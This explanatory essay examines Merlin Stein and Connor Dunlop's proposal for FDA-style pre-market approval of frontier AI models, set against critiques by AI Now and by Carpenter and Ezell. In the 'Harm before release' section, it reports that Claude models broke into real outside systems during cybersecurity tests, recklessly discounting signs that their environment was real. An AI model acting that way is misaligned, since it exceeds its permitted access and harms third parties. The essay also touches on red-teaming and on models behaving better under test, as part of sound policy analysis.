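# Merlin Stein's case for pre-market approval of frontier AI and the limits of the FDA analogy

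## Stein's report and how the FDA approves high-risk products

Under pre-market approval, a company may not sell a product until a regulator accepts the evidence for it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this rule to new drugs and the riskiest medical devices. The federal agency has about 18,000 staff and had a budget of around $8 billion in 2023, roughly half of it from mandatory fees on the companies it oversees. Pre-market approval is a form of approval regulation, in which a product must pass tests set by law or by a regulator before it can go on the market. The maker has to show that the product is safe, rather than the FDA having to show that it is dangerous.

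In December 2023, the researchers Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop asked how a similar rule could work for foundation models, which are AI models that can do a wide range of tasks and on which companies build other products. The usual example at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT. The most capable foundation models at any given time are called frontier AI. Their discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, *Safe before sale*, recommends requiring developers of such models to satisfy a regulator before release. The institute is a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society.

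By then the comparison with the FDA was common in Washington. In May 2023 the AI researcher Gary Marcus told a Senate hearing that the first priority should be a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread deployment. The prominent AI scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio made similar calls, and 43 submissions to a US government consultation on AI accountability mentioned the FDA as an inspiration. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a US group that studies the power of technology companies, reports that both industry leaders and regulators wanted stronger standards in 2023. Few of these people explained which parts of the FDA's process they meant, or how a procedure for drugs and medical devices would apply to a model with no single purpose. Stein and Dunlop wrote their paper to address both questions.

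### The authors and their evidence

Stein is from Germany and studied economics at Tübingen and Oxford. Before his doctorate he advised companies, governments and non-profits at Boston Consulting Group. His research at Oxford is on who audits AI and how reliably, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's profile *Merlin Stein*. He was a doctoral candidate when he wrote the report with Dunlop, who led the Ada Lovelace Institute's work on EU policy.

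He has since joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists him as a contributor, and Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gives both the institute and Oxford as his affiliations. That paper, from March 2026, tracks 177,436 software tools that AI systems use to read data or take actions such as sending emails, so his interest in oversight now extends to products already in use. He was also one of about seventy informal reviewers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a survey of the research for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). That report makes no policy recommendations, so his credit there does not support the case for pre-market approval.

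*Safe before sale* is based on a literature review and 20 interviews: nine with civil society organisations, six with specialists in medical software regulation (including former FDA leaders), three with leading AI laboratories and two with outside evaluators and auditors of AI. Stein and Dunlop concede that the sample is small and that many interviewees may strongly favour an FDA model. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how the FDA works, which former officials know first-hand, than of whether AI needs similar regulation, since people who favour the FDA model would be expected to say that it does.

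The report's scope is also narrow. It examines under what conditions FDA-style approval reduces risk, and how regulators within one country might apply it to foundation models. It does not try to determine whether the FDA's approach is the best one for AI, and it leaves open whether AI needs its own agency. It describes some of the FDA's faults, including a reliance on industry experts that can lead to regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. But it sets aside the agency's political economy, meaning the interests and pressures that made a strict regulator possible and keep it strict. This is a large omission for anyone who hopes to copy the FDA, and the report acknowledges it by including why the FDA is able to be so cautious in its list of open questions.

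### Device classes and the laws behind them

Stein and Dunlop compare frontier AI mainly to medical devices, especially medical software, whereas the AI Now Institute's chapter on the agency, *I. The Food and Drug Administration*, concentrates on drugs. Software counts as a device when its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing breast cancer or controlling a patient's oxygen under anaesthesia. Some of these products already contain narrow AI, so the FDA has had to adapt a procedure that began with drugs to the way developers write and update code.

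The FDA sorts devices into three classes by the harm they could do. Class I devices carry low risk, Class II devices carry medium risk, and Class III devices could cause severe harm, for instance because they are invasive, support life or may guide critical clinical decisions. The class determines how much evidence the maker must supply. Class III devices need the FDA's approval before sale. The agency can use accredited outside reviewers for Class II devices, and software that is low-risk or similar to a product already on the market goes through a much shorter process. Stein and Dunlop hold up the Class III process as a model for AI, though they mention in a footnote that only about 2% of medical software falls into that class.

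Congress gave the FDA its powers in stages. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded food and drugs, but it did not make companies test a medicine before they sold it. Bills to widen the agency's powers failed between 1930 and 1937. In 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained an untested and toxic solvent, killed more than 100 people. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. From then on, the FDA reviewed the safety of new drugs before sale, and it no longer had to prove that a seller intended fraud.

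The FDA gained power over efficacy in 1962, after it had refused to approve thalidomide, a drug for pregnant women that caused deformities in an estimated 20,000 children worldwide. Efficacy is the probability that a product benefits a defined group of people when they use it for a given problem. That year's Kefauver-Harris Amendment required companies to supply substantial evidence that a new drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe. Thalidomide was a failure of safety, but safety and efficacy are hard to judge separately. Calling a medical product safe means judging its risk acceptable, and a regulator can hardly do that without knowing what the patient stands to gain. The pre-market rules of 1938 and 1962 covered drugs, and Congress extended pre-market approval to the riskiest devices in 1976.

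### The five steps

Stein and Dunlop divide the FDA's process into five steps, simplifying it by combining features of the drug and device routes. They illustrate it with hypothetical software that finds a suitable vein in an image of a patient's arm and guides a human or robotic hand to take blood.

In the first step, development, the developer decides what the product is for and which class it belongs to, which shapes all later testing. While training the model, the developer runs its own tests and documents its data and algorithms in a quality management system, a standard set of procedures and records that the FDA can inspect later. Stein and Dunlop suppose that the FDA would treat the blood-taking software as a diagnostic device and put it in Class III.

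The next stage is pre-clinical research into basic safety, which for a drug means tests on animals. The developer also proposes endpoints for the FDA to approve. An endpoint is an outcome, chosen before a trial begins, that both sides will use to judge safety or efficacy. For a heart stent, it could be the percentage reduction in major cardiac events. The FDA often starts with a broad criterion, such as that the product should not harm the body, and makes it more specific as early evidence comes in. The blood-taking software would normally skip the animal tests because it automates a procedure clinicians already carry out.

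In the third step, clinical research, people try the product. An ethics board reviews the trial plan, and the FDA must approve it before the trial can start. This is an approval gate, a point in development or sale that a product may pass only with the regulator's consent. Drug trials usually run in three phases. The first involves fewer than 100 people and looks for a safe dose. The second involves up to several hundred patients for as long as two years, and the third up to 3,000 volunteers for one to four years. In the example, the developer of the blood-taking software proposes a lighter trial, and the FDA agrees. The developer will observe the device in use at 15 facilities with 50 patients each, without a randomised comparison group, and aims to show 98% accuracy and shorter waiting times.

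Review is the fourth step and the main check before sale. Specialist FDA staff examine everything the developer submits, and they may inspect its records and premises. The submission states the product's intended uses and limits. For software, it also contains a change control plan, which sets out the updates the developer may make later without fresh approval. A new use always needs a new approval. After the review, the FDA approves the product or asks for more evidence. Because the blood-taking software is novel, the agency might first put the open questions to an advisory committee of outside experts.

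In the last step, post-market monitoring, the FDA collects and acts on evidence of harm after a product is on sale. It keeps a database of adverse events, reviews safety and efficacy data every six to twelve months, and can recall a product. In the example, someone reports a safety incident, and the FDA inspects the developer's facilities and internal emails. Every six months it also checks a 1% sample of patient data and interviews patients and staff at one randomly chosen facility.

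Throughout their report, Stein and Dunlop distinguish risk origination, the point where a risk first arises, from risk proliferation, the point where it spreads beyond control. The gates sit between the two, where they do the most good because the regulator can already identify the risk and can still contain it. If the images used to train the blood-taking software show too few patients with dark skin, the risk originates in training and proliferates when clinics across the country buy the product. The trial and the review both fall in between. Such gates can still miss some unequal effects on different groups, which come to light only once the developer has said where people will use the device, for example in a hospital or a care home.

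### What an agreed endpoint decides

The 98% accuracy target defines what counts as good enough, so a trial can test whether the software meets it. Stein and Dunlop do not give a count of successes, so suppose the software finds a usable vein in 735 of the 750 patients, which is exactly 98%. If the patients are independent, the standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 750), or about 0.0051. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about one percentage point, so the true accuracy plausibly lies between 97% and 99%.

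Whether the developer has shown 98% accuracy depends on the rule in the trial plan. If the observed rate has to reach 98%, the developer needs at least 735 successes. If the whole margin of error has to lie at or above 98%, the developer needs at least 741 by the same formula. Either rule gives a yes or a no, and because the FDA approved the rule before the trial, the developer cannot switch to the easier one after seeing the results.

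Assuming independence makes the trial look somewhat more precise than it is. Patients at one clinic share staff, lighting and equipment, so their results tend to be similar. With 50 patients per site, a correlation of even 0.02 between patients at the same site would multiply the variance by 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98 and widen the margin of error to about 1.4 points.

Rare injuries are harder to detect in a trial of this size. In the example, the developer reports no significant adverse events among 750 patients, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 750, or one patient in 250. At that rate, a million blood samples would lead to about 4,000 injuries. No one could rule this out at approval, which is a good reason for the FDA to keep collecting reports after the product goes on sale.

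A product also does not have to beat the existing standard of care on every measure. Stein and Dunlop describe software that controls a patient's oxygen slightly less well than a health professional would. It may still be worth having if it saves enough staff time for more patients to be treated.

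## The argument for an approval gate, premise by premise

In their paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop spread the case for an approval gate over several chapters and never number its premises. It comes down to five:

1. Foundation models are at least as complex as Class III devices, more novel, and possibly as dangerous.
2. A regulator must catch a risk after it becomes identifiable and before it proliferates. For foundation models, the best moment is just before wide release.
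3. Developers' assessments of their own models are weaker than independent ones.
4. The power to refuse sale makes developers produce evidence of safety.
5. Approval gates teach the regulator, so it can start by requiring disclosure and exploratory tests and set fixed thresholds as it learns.

Stein and Dunlop conclude that developers should need approval before release, but they word this more firmly in some places than in others. In the summary and the recommendations, they write that regulators "should introduce" the gate, and in their general principles they call on regulators to enforce an approval process. Where they describe the gate in detail, they write only that regulators "should consider" it. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because most of it comes from other industries.

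### The comparison with Class III devices

Few people dispute that foundation models are complex and novel. At the institute's May 2023 roundtable, participants from industry, government and civil society largely agreed that there was no established state of the art for developing them safely. But complexity and novelty alone do not justify an approval gate, and the comparison with Class III devices depends on the models also being dangerous. A new film-editing program can be complex and novel, yet nobody would make its developer run the equivalent of a clinical trial.

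Stein and Dunlop's evidence of danger comes from their interviewees, warnings from researchers such as Russell and Bengio, and a 2023 statement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic feared that, without countermeasures, AI could make biological threats worse within two or three years. Stein and Dunlop add that a foundation model can do wider damage than a medical device, because a single fault can carry over into every product that other companies build on it.

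All this is expert judgement rather than a record of harm, and they admit that modelling of the risks is poor or non-existent. They reply that the FDA gained much of its power only after people had been hurt, and that governments should not wait until AI has hurt people too. That is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it does not settle how strict the rules should be.

Stein's later work leaves the danger just as uncertain. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) rated the harm that various industries could do to outsiders. They gave medical software a high rating, but concluded only that advanced AI's could be low or high, depending on how the industry develops.

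Novelty also makes a gate harder to design. Stein and Dunlop point out that the FDA can regulate even software with many uses, such as general software for dispensing drugs. Experts agree on how such software could hurt people, and it can do so only after the maker distributes it. Neither is yet true of foundation models.

### Why the gate comes before release

Stein and Dunlop use two examples to show how hard it is to say where a risk begins. If a model produces racial stereotypes, the cause could be its training data, how the developer cleaned that data, the choice of users or what those users ask for. People have also reportedly used GPT-4 to write code for phishing, the theft of personal information through deceptive messages. That ability might have arisen when the model learned to program or when OpenAI opened it to the public, and it could then have spread through a leak, a chatbot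 or another company's product.

They respond that sector regulators, such as those for health or energy, would deal with risks that depend on how someone uses a model. A check on the foundation model just before release would cover risks that cut across uses or could spread very widely. If the regulator left these risks to the companies that build products on the model, the risks might spread before those companies addressed them.

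A gate at release works only for risks that tests can find by then. A tester can check before release whether a model writes convincing phishing code, but a harm that depends on a use nobody has thought of will be discovered only later. The gate also comes too late if thieves copy the model during training. The timing argument therefore supports oversight during training and after release as well, and Stein and Dunlop recommend both.

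This premise also applies more strongly to models that people can download, because the developer cannot get the copies back. Other developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). They can usually correct a fault after release, so approval beforehand matters less.

Stein and Dunlop leave open whether the gate should cover all foundation models or only a top tier. They suggest sorting models partly by features the developer knows before release, such as how general the model is and how people will access it. They would also count its users, queries and dependent products, but those figures do not exist until the model is released. A regulator could use them to put later versions of a popular model under stricter rules, but not to decide whether the first release needs approval.

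### Who should test the models

According to Stein and Dunlop, self-assessments and audits by the developer's own contractors have consistently been worse than audits by governments or accredited third parties. The research they cite is mostly about auditing in other fields, but an AI auditor who wants more work from a company also has a motive to go easy on it. AI has few settled tests, however, so someone testing a frontier model may have to invent one, while an accountant can check a company's books against written rules. Developers employ many of the people best able to invent such tests, so an independent tester may be less competent.

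To weigh independence against competence, Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes from other industries, eight in the United States and one in the EU. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, companies' annual reports, credit ratings, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. For each, they recorded who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

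They also scored four factors that make up what they call criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how much outsiders could suffer, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies do more of the auditing where criticality is high and a few firms dominate the market. In aviation, for example, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

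Stein and colleagues use this pattern to derive three steps for governments. First, governments assess how critical an audit is, since a critical audit needs a public body or an auditor appointed by one. Second, they consider efficiency, meaning who has or could build the necessary staff, skills and access. No agency could examine every radio device itself, for example. Third, they match auditors to tasks using both criteria.

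For frontier AI, they recommend that public bodies help run the most sensitive model tests. These tests concern critical risks, such as those to national security, involve sensitive information, and require access to a model's inner workings. The testing team could also include outside experts and senior staff from the developer. Private auditors under public supervision could review company governance and run most security checks and standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions).

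The study doesn't measure how well the nine regimes work or what caused the differences between them. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime is effective when its auditors suit the conditions in the industry, and they acknowledge that politics and history shaped the regimes too. The scores are also rough. For example, they rated the harm that medical software could do to outsiders as high, based on the UK government's estimate for an accident involving dangerous goods. That estimate is a limited impact with a likelihood of 1–5%, which looks low by the study's own cut-offs.

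They score seven factors from 1 to 3, the four for criticality and three others. Medical software averages 2.29, and frontier AI ranges from 1.7 to 2.86. The case for public testers therefore depends on AI proving to be in the upper part of that range.

### How many staff public testing would take

Stein and colleagues also estimated how many people a public body would need. They counted the auditing staff at each industry's US regulator, divided that number by the industry's revenue, and scaled the result to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion a year.

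That revenue figure is now far out of date. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year in August 2026. The Straits Times reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), which fits that estimate. The last column of this table shows the study's ranges multiplied by 4.2 (105/25).

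| Industry | US auditing staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Scaled to $25 billion | Scaled to $105 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.54 | 100–200 | 420–840 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.92 | 600–900 | 2,520–3,780 |

The new column uses the worldwide revenue of two companies, whereas the original figure covered the whole industry in the United States alone. Anthropic's revenue includes the full price of sales through cloud providers, while OpenAI's includes only its own share. Most importantly, the method assumes that a regulator's workload grows in step with revenue. Developers can increase revenue by selling the same few models to many more customers, without adding to the number of models to test. Stein and colleagues call their figures rough first approximations and warn that the size of the industry need not track the demand for audits.

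Counting tasks avoids this problem. The study also draws on estimates from 11 specialists of how many people each kind of test would need within a few years if AI proves highly critical. For a single model, each of these would take 10 to 100 people for a month: attempts by experts to provoke dangerous behaviour, tests of tendencies such as deception, studies of how people use the model, and assessments of its effects on society. Judging the evidence would take another 3 to 20 people for a month.

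Adding these ranges gives 43 to 420 person-months per model. A regulator that examines 12 models or major updates a year needs between 43 and 420 people for these tasks. This range is much closer to the medical-device figures than to the aviation ones, and it broadly fits the study's recommendation of hundreds of staff.

### What the power to refuse sale adds

Developers know far more about their models than governments do, and the release of ChatGPT caught governments off guard. If a regulator has to prove danger before it can act, a developer has little reason to look for problems, because what it finds could be used against it. An approval gate reverses this incentive, because the developer can't sell its model until it provides evidence of safety. A former chief counsel of the FDA told Stein and Dunlop that when industry bears the burden of proof, "there is interest in educating the FDA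 about the technology".

A developer, however, wants its model to pass, so if it runs twenty tests it may want to submit only the fifteen that went well. Stein and Dunlop warn against relying on one-off tests, citing the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company fitted its cars with a device to defeat the official checks. The FDA guards against such behaviour by approving the trial plan in advance and demanding the underlying records as well as the results. An AI regulator would need similar powers, or approval would depend as much on how well developers presented their evidence as on whether their models were safe.

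Critics of third-party audits under the EU's AI Act pointed out that few people outside AI companies have the necessary expertise. Putting the burden of proof on developers also eases this problem, because the companies' own experts produce most of the evidence and the regulator judges it. The staffing estimates still matter because the regulator needs experts to judge that evidence.

Stein and Dunlop support this premise with testimony from people who know the FDA well. They do not compare the evidence that companies produce with and without an approval gate, so the size of the effect is unknown.

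### Learning before setting thresholds

A burden of proof is of little use until developers know what they have to prove, and foundation models had no agreed endpoints in 2023. Stein and Dunlop propose starting with light approval requirements and extensive disclosure. Developers would submit their documents and the results of exploratory tests. As the regulator learned which evidence was useful, it would set standard benchmarks and thresholds and update them through binding guidance instead of waiting for new laws.

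Until there is a threshold, the regulator could approve every complete file, but then the gate would amount to a disclosure rule. It could instead refuse models on its own judgement, but then developers could not know in advance what would pass. Stein and Dunlop do not choose between these options. They want light requirements early on, but also want developers to prove safety from the start.

To show that a regulator can learn in this way, they point to success in fields such as health, but their source is an essay on their own institute's website. The 2024 study offers better support. Stein and colleagues found that in several industries, including aviation and health care, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information. What they learned allowed these bodies to write more standard rules and, over time, to leave some audits to private firms.

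Companies have not always volunteered what they knew. Stein and colleagues mention oil companies' research on climate change and the information that auditors withheld in the scandal at the energy company Enron. These cases show why regulators need access to information, but a government could require access without requiring approval. Whether it also needs an approval gate depends on how much useful evidence companies would hand over if their sales did not depend on doing so.

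### One model from training to recall

Stein and Dunlop turn the argument into 16 recommendations, which go well beyond the approval gate. Two are general conditions. Governments should fund the regulator at least as well as aviation or nuclear regulators, partly through fees from large developers, and the law should make clear who is liable for harm at each point in the supply chain. A hypothetical example shows how the other 14 fit together. A company plans to train a model called Heron and sell access to it through an API.

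Before training starts, the company notifies the regulator. The firm that supplies the computing power checks who its customer is and registers its chips, so that a large undeclared training run would stand out. During training, the company documents Heron's data and design, tests its capabilities and assesses its risks. The regulator or approved researchers can examine the training data under tight security. The company also lists the changes it expects to make to Heron later, and any other substantial change will trigger new safety checks.

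When Heron is ready, the company's staff look for faults by attacking it as a malicious user would, and outside auditors test it again. The company may also try Heron in a sandbox, a small-scale release in realistic conditions under the regulator's supervision. Until there are enough auditors and sandboxes, the regulator could instead limit access to a group such as vetted researchers. The company adds a way to detect text that Heron has written and submits all its evidence.

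The regulator now decides whether Heron can go on sale. If it is unsure, it can consult a committee of independent experts, industry representatives and members of the public. Suppose it asks for more tests on phishing and approves Heron after seeing the results.

This approval does not cover every use. A software firm wants to use Heron to allocate doctors' time according to how patients describe their symptoms. Because a mistake could injure someone, the firm must assess the risks of this use and its wider effects on society, and the health regulator must approve the product. The firm could supply evidence by observing the software at a few hospitals. This review is easier than it would be for an unknown model because Heron already has general approval. The firm must also tell users and patients that the product runs on Heron, explain simply how it works, and say whether they can ask for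 a human decision.

Six months after the launch, nurses notice that the software gives low priority to patients who describe their symptoms in broken English. They report it through a complaints channel that the firm and Heron's developer have to provide. Patients could also turn to an AI ombudsman, an office that Stein and Dunlop think governments should consider. The firm and the developer report the incident to the regulator, which they would have to do even for a near miss. The regulator inspects the developer's records, and the law protects an engineer who reveals that the company already knew about the fault.

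If the developer cannot fix Heron, it must restrict, suspend or retire the model. If it had offered Heron for download, the websites hosting copies would also be expected to remove them. Stein and Dunlop list the feasibility of such recalls among their open questions. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but every hospital and business that depends on the model would lose it at the same time. If people have downloaded the model, no one could be sure of finding every copy.

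## Where AI differs from drugs and medical devices

The FDA can recall a drug because it knows what the drug is, who makes it and how it reaches patients. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's regulation of drugs. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argue that approval regulation works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and the company, observe development and testing, measure the main risks, and stop anyone who sells without permission. A company can hardly hide a new drug, because it needs the FDA's permission to test the drug on people and insurers generally pay only for products on their lists.

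Frontier AI does not yet meet all these conditions. Carpenter and Ezell think it could in future, so they treat the mismatches as problems to solve rather than proof that approval cannot work. Four mismatches matter most for Stein and Dunlop's proposed design: models have no fixed purpose, they keep changing, nobody has agreed how safe they must be, and they can do harm before anyone sells them.

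### A product with no single use

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, and the maker only has to provide evidence for that use. A foundation model has too many uses for any regulator to test them all before release. It can draft a contract, comment on a rash or write software, and its developer does not have to claim that it does any of these well.

In their paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop propose requiring approval for the model itself and having sector regulators oversee its applications. They base this on the FDA's rules for off-the-shelf software, which device makers buy rather than write. A maker needs additional approval to use such software where a fault could cause severe harm, unless the FDA has already approved it for that context. Similarly, general approval of the hypothetical model Heron would cover most products that use it, and only risky uses would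 need a sector regulator's consent.

The AI Now Institute has doubts about requiring approval for the model itself. It concludes that the FDA's methods fit applications best, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and works. To approve a model, a regulator would have to identify all the possible harms in advance, which may be impossible. AI Now suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with system-wide risks. At a minimum, it wants developers to document their models and training data clearly.

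The FDA now faces the same question. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use AI to produce text, images or other content. The paper invites comments but doesn't change policy, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that device makers would have to evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model inside it. The model's developer could voluntarily file information about the model with the FDA, and device makers could refer to that file with the developer's permission. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

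The FDA's approach is therefore closer to AI Now's than to Stein's. But the agency's job is to regulate medical products, so its choice is weak evidence that approval of general-purpose models would fail. Because the proposal doesn't require approval of the model itself, each device maker must prove the safety of a product whose main component belongs to another company, and that company may decline to file anything. Mandatory approval of the model would make its developer supply the evidence once, for everyone who builds on it.

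Stein's division leaves a gap, however. Approving the model before release can cover dangers that hardly depend on the setting, such as help with cyberattacks, and sector regulators can cover uses such as diagnosis. For the many uses in between, the design relies mainly on complaints and monitoring after release. According to Covington, the FDA acknowledges that health care already uses generative AI in ways that may fall outside its device rules, but does not specify which. Someone who asks a general chatbot about chest pain may be using a product that no health regulator has reviewed.

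### When an update becomes a new product

A drug contains the same molecule for as long as it is on sale, so results from thousands of patients are all evidence about one product. But AI developers keep updating their models, and their customers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, or connect it to software that lets it take actions. Carpenter and Ezell point out that any of these steps can change the risks. The regulator then has to decide which versions count as new products and whether evidence about one version applies to the others.

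Stein and Dunlop would adapt the FDA's change control plans so that only substantial changes outside a model's plan would lead to further safety checks. According to Covington, the first of these plans at the FDA appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

Such plans suit routine updates, but developers cannot always predict what a new version will be able to do. The plans also depend on honest reporting, and Stein and Dunlop mention that aviation companies have underreported changes to avoid costs such as retraining. A plan binds only the company that wrote it. If people can download the model, anyone with enough skill can fine-tune it without telling the developer or the regulator.

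Another warning comes from the FDA's shorter 510(k) route, which lets a company market a device by showing that it resembles an existing one, called its predicate. The new device can then become the predicate for the next. Over several generations, devices can drift far from the use the FDA originally approved, a problem researchers call predicate creep.

AI updates could drift in the same way. Suppose a regulator approves a model that completes 10% of the tasks in a test of hacking skill, and requires new checks whenever an update adds more than five percentage points. If the developer then releases ten updates that add four points each, the model will complete 50% of the tasks without ever triggering a check. If the regulator instead compared each update with the last approved version, the second update would trigger a check because the model would have gained eight points. Stein and Dunlop's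 proposal needs a rule for which version to use for comparison, but they do not specify one.

Because no plan can foresee every change, they also want extensive monitoring after release. Developers might have to disclose how people use their models, much as online platforms publish transparency reports. Recognised independent organisations could trigger an audit by reporting concerns. Research such as Stein's 2026 study of the tools that AI agents use can track such changes across the market.

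The FDA's record shows how hard it is to get evidence once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs the agency approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies, or 31%. AI Now also finds that the FDA's power drops significantly after a product enters the market.

In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for thorough monitoring afterwards. This would work badly if companies did not do the monitoring. An AI regulator could guard against this by approving a model for a fixed period and renewing the approval only if the developer had supplied the promised data.

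### Refusing a model without agreed endpoints

As a stopgap, Stein and Dunlop propose basing approval on disclosure and exploratory evidence. But this sets no limit on acceptable risk, so the regulator would have no clear ground for refusing a developer that discloses everything, including alarming results.

AI Now focuses on benefits. The FDA weighs safety and efficacy together, whereas AI policy has concentrated on harm and paid less attention to the benefits that might justify it. AI Now therefore sees the lack of an agreed measure of efficacy as a good starting point for regulation. Developers would have to explain which problems a system addresses and what benefits it offers, and profit or growth should not be the main measure. Some kinds of AI product might not pass such a test, because researchers have often failed to reproduce published machine learning results.

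This argument is strong for applications. If a company claims that its software picks better employees, a regulator can ask for proof and refuse approval without it. The argument is weaker for foundation models, and AI Now concedes that makers of general-purpose systems are less likely to make specific, testable claims. Frontier models are also now so useful for programming and mathematics that most developers could easily show some benefit. The regulator would still need a limit on danger, because the same skill can be both useful and dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them.

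Carpenter and Ezell explain why such a limit is hard to set. Drug regulators usually know which harms to look for. They can measure liver damage, estimate how often a drug causes it and predict what will happen to the patients. Trials also include enough people for ordinary statistics to work. With AI, experts can list some possible disasters but can't assign them probabilities, which is called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. There may be other disasters nobody has imagined.

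Testing only partly solves this, because people who attack a model to find its faults tend to try scenarios they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in real use.

Random testing offers limited reassurance even about a known danger. Suppose testers send a model 3,000 randomly chosen everyday requests and get no dangerous answers. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. That may be acceptable for ordinary users, but someone who wants a dangerous answer can keep trying. At that rate, 700 independent attempts give about an even chance of success (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50). A skilled attacker would choose more promising wordings and need fewer attempts. Drug trials do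 not have this problem, because no one is trying to make the drug fail.

The FDA has run into a similar difficulty with generative AI. It usually tests software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but its discussion paper warns that the range of generative AI's inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, an article by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

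Under one option in the paper, device makers would set in advance the scope of the tests, the scoring rules, the expert judges and the criteria for success. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that the makers could then confirm the results in realistic conditions. They might have clinicians judge the software's answers to real cases, or run it alongside normal care without acting on its output, and not every device would need a new clinical trial.

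The same method could strengthen Stein's stopgap. The developer of a foundation model would propose in advance which results should count as failure, and the regulator would accept the criteria or demand stricter ones. The regulator could then refuse the model under a standard both sides knew before the tests, even if no general threshold existed. This would work best for specific dangers, such as a novice using the model to carry out a cyberattack. It would not cover harms nobody had thought to list. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest possible rule whenever someone can imagine a catastrophe.

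### Harm before release

An experimental drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and poses little further risk. Carpenter and Ezell note that an unreleased AI model is harder to contain, because someone could steal it or build a similar one.

A developer's own tests can also do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Requiring approval before release cannot prevent such accidents, because they result from testing, not sale. It could make them more frequent by requiring more tests of dangerous abilities.

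The earlier checks that Stein and Dunlop propose would help somewhat. Developers would notify the regulator of large training runs, so it would know which powerful models were on the way. They would also have to report incidents during internal testing, and perhaps near misses, with penalties for failing to. Stein and Dunlop want guidance on reporting that is clear enough that companies cannot plead ignorance, but flexible enough to cover unexpected harms. After one break-in, a report could prompt other developers to check their own test systems, but it would come too late to prevent the first.

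The FDA's advance approval of trial plans is a stronger model because it accounts for the risk that a test itself can injure people. Stein and Dunlop describe this step but do not recommend an equivalent for dangerous AI tests. An AI regulator could ask how testers will isolate the model, who will watch it and how they can stop it, and refuse permission if the answers are inadequate. Carpenter and Ezell ask more broadly whether developers should need approval for large training runs, some later modifications, or running the data centres that hold regulated models.

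A pre-market approval rule depends on the regulator knowing what developers are doing. Large training runs use so much computing power that data-centre operators could detect them. Fine-tuning takes far less, and cheaper training methods could allow many small laboratories to build powerful models. Developers in other countries may be outside the regulator's reach.

Carpenter and Ezell think international rules matter far more for AI than for medicine, because the risks from AI can spread across borders. A dangerous pill mainly harms the people who take it, whereas someone can use a stolen or downloaded model to attack people in a country whose regulator refused to approve it. National approval would therefore give only partial protection unless other countries adopted similar minimum standards and helped monitor development.

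### Building up to approval

Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles to approval regulation for frontier AI. Regulators would struggle to enforce strict rules on testing and release, and there are no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. They think the lack of indicators may be the more important obstacle, but that both could shrink as regulators and researchers learn.

Drug regulation developed over most of a century. Its approval gates depended on progress in pharmacology and statistics, and experience with approval then led to new methods, such as the surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. In a cancer trial, for example, researchers can measure tumour growth long before they know how many patients will survive. A model's score on a hacking test could play a similar role for AI, but researchers would first have to show that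 it predicts real attacks.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from lighter rules, such as duties to register models and report test results, which raise many of the same questions about what to regulate and how to test it. Countries could also try different approaches and copy the ones that work. This need not lead to ever weaker rules. Europe long had looser drug approval than the United States but eventually moved towards the American standard.

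Stein and Dunlop would require pre-market approval early and make the requirement more precise over time, whereas Carpenter and Ezell leave open whether AI regulation should ever include one. But Carpenter and Ezell's account of the FDA supports an early requirement in two ways. A regulator has more control over how companies test their products when it needs the results to decide on approval. Companies also have a reason to cooperate if they will soon need approval for their next product, and AI developers release new models often.

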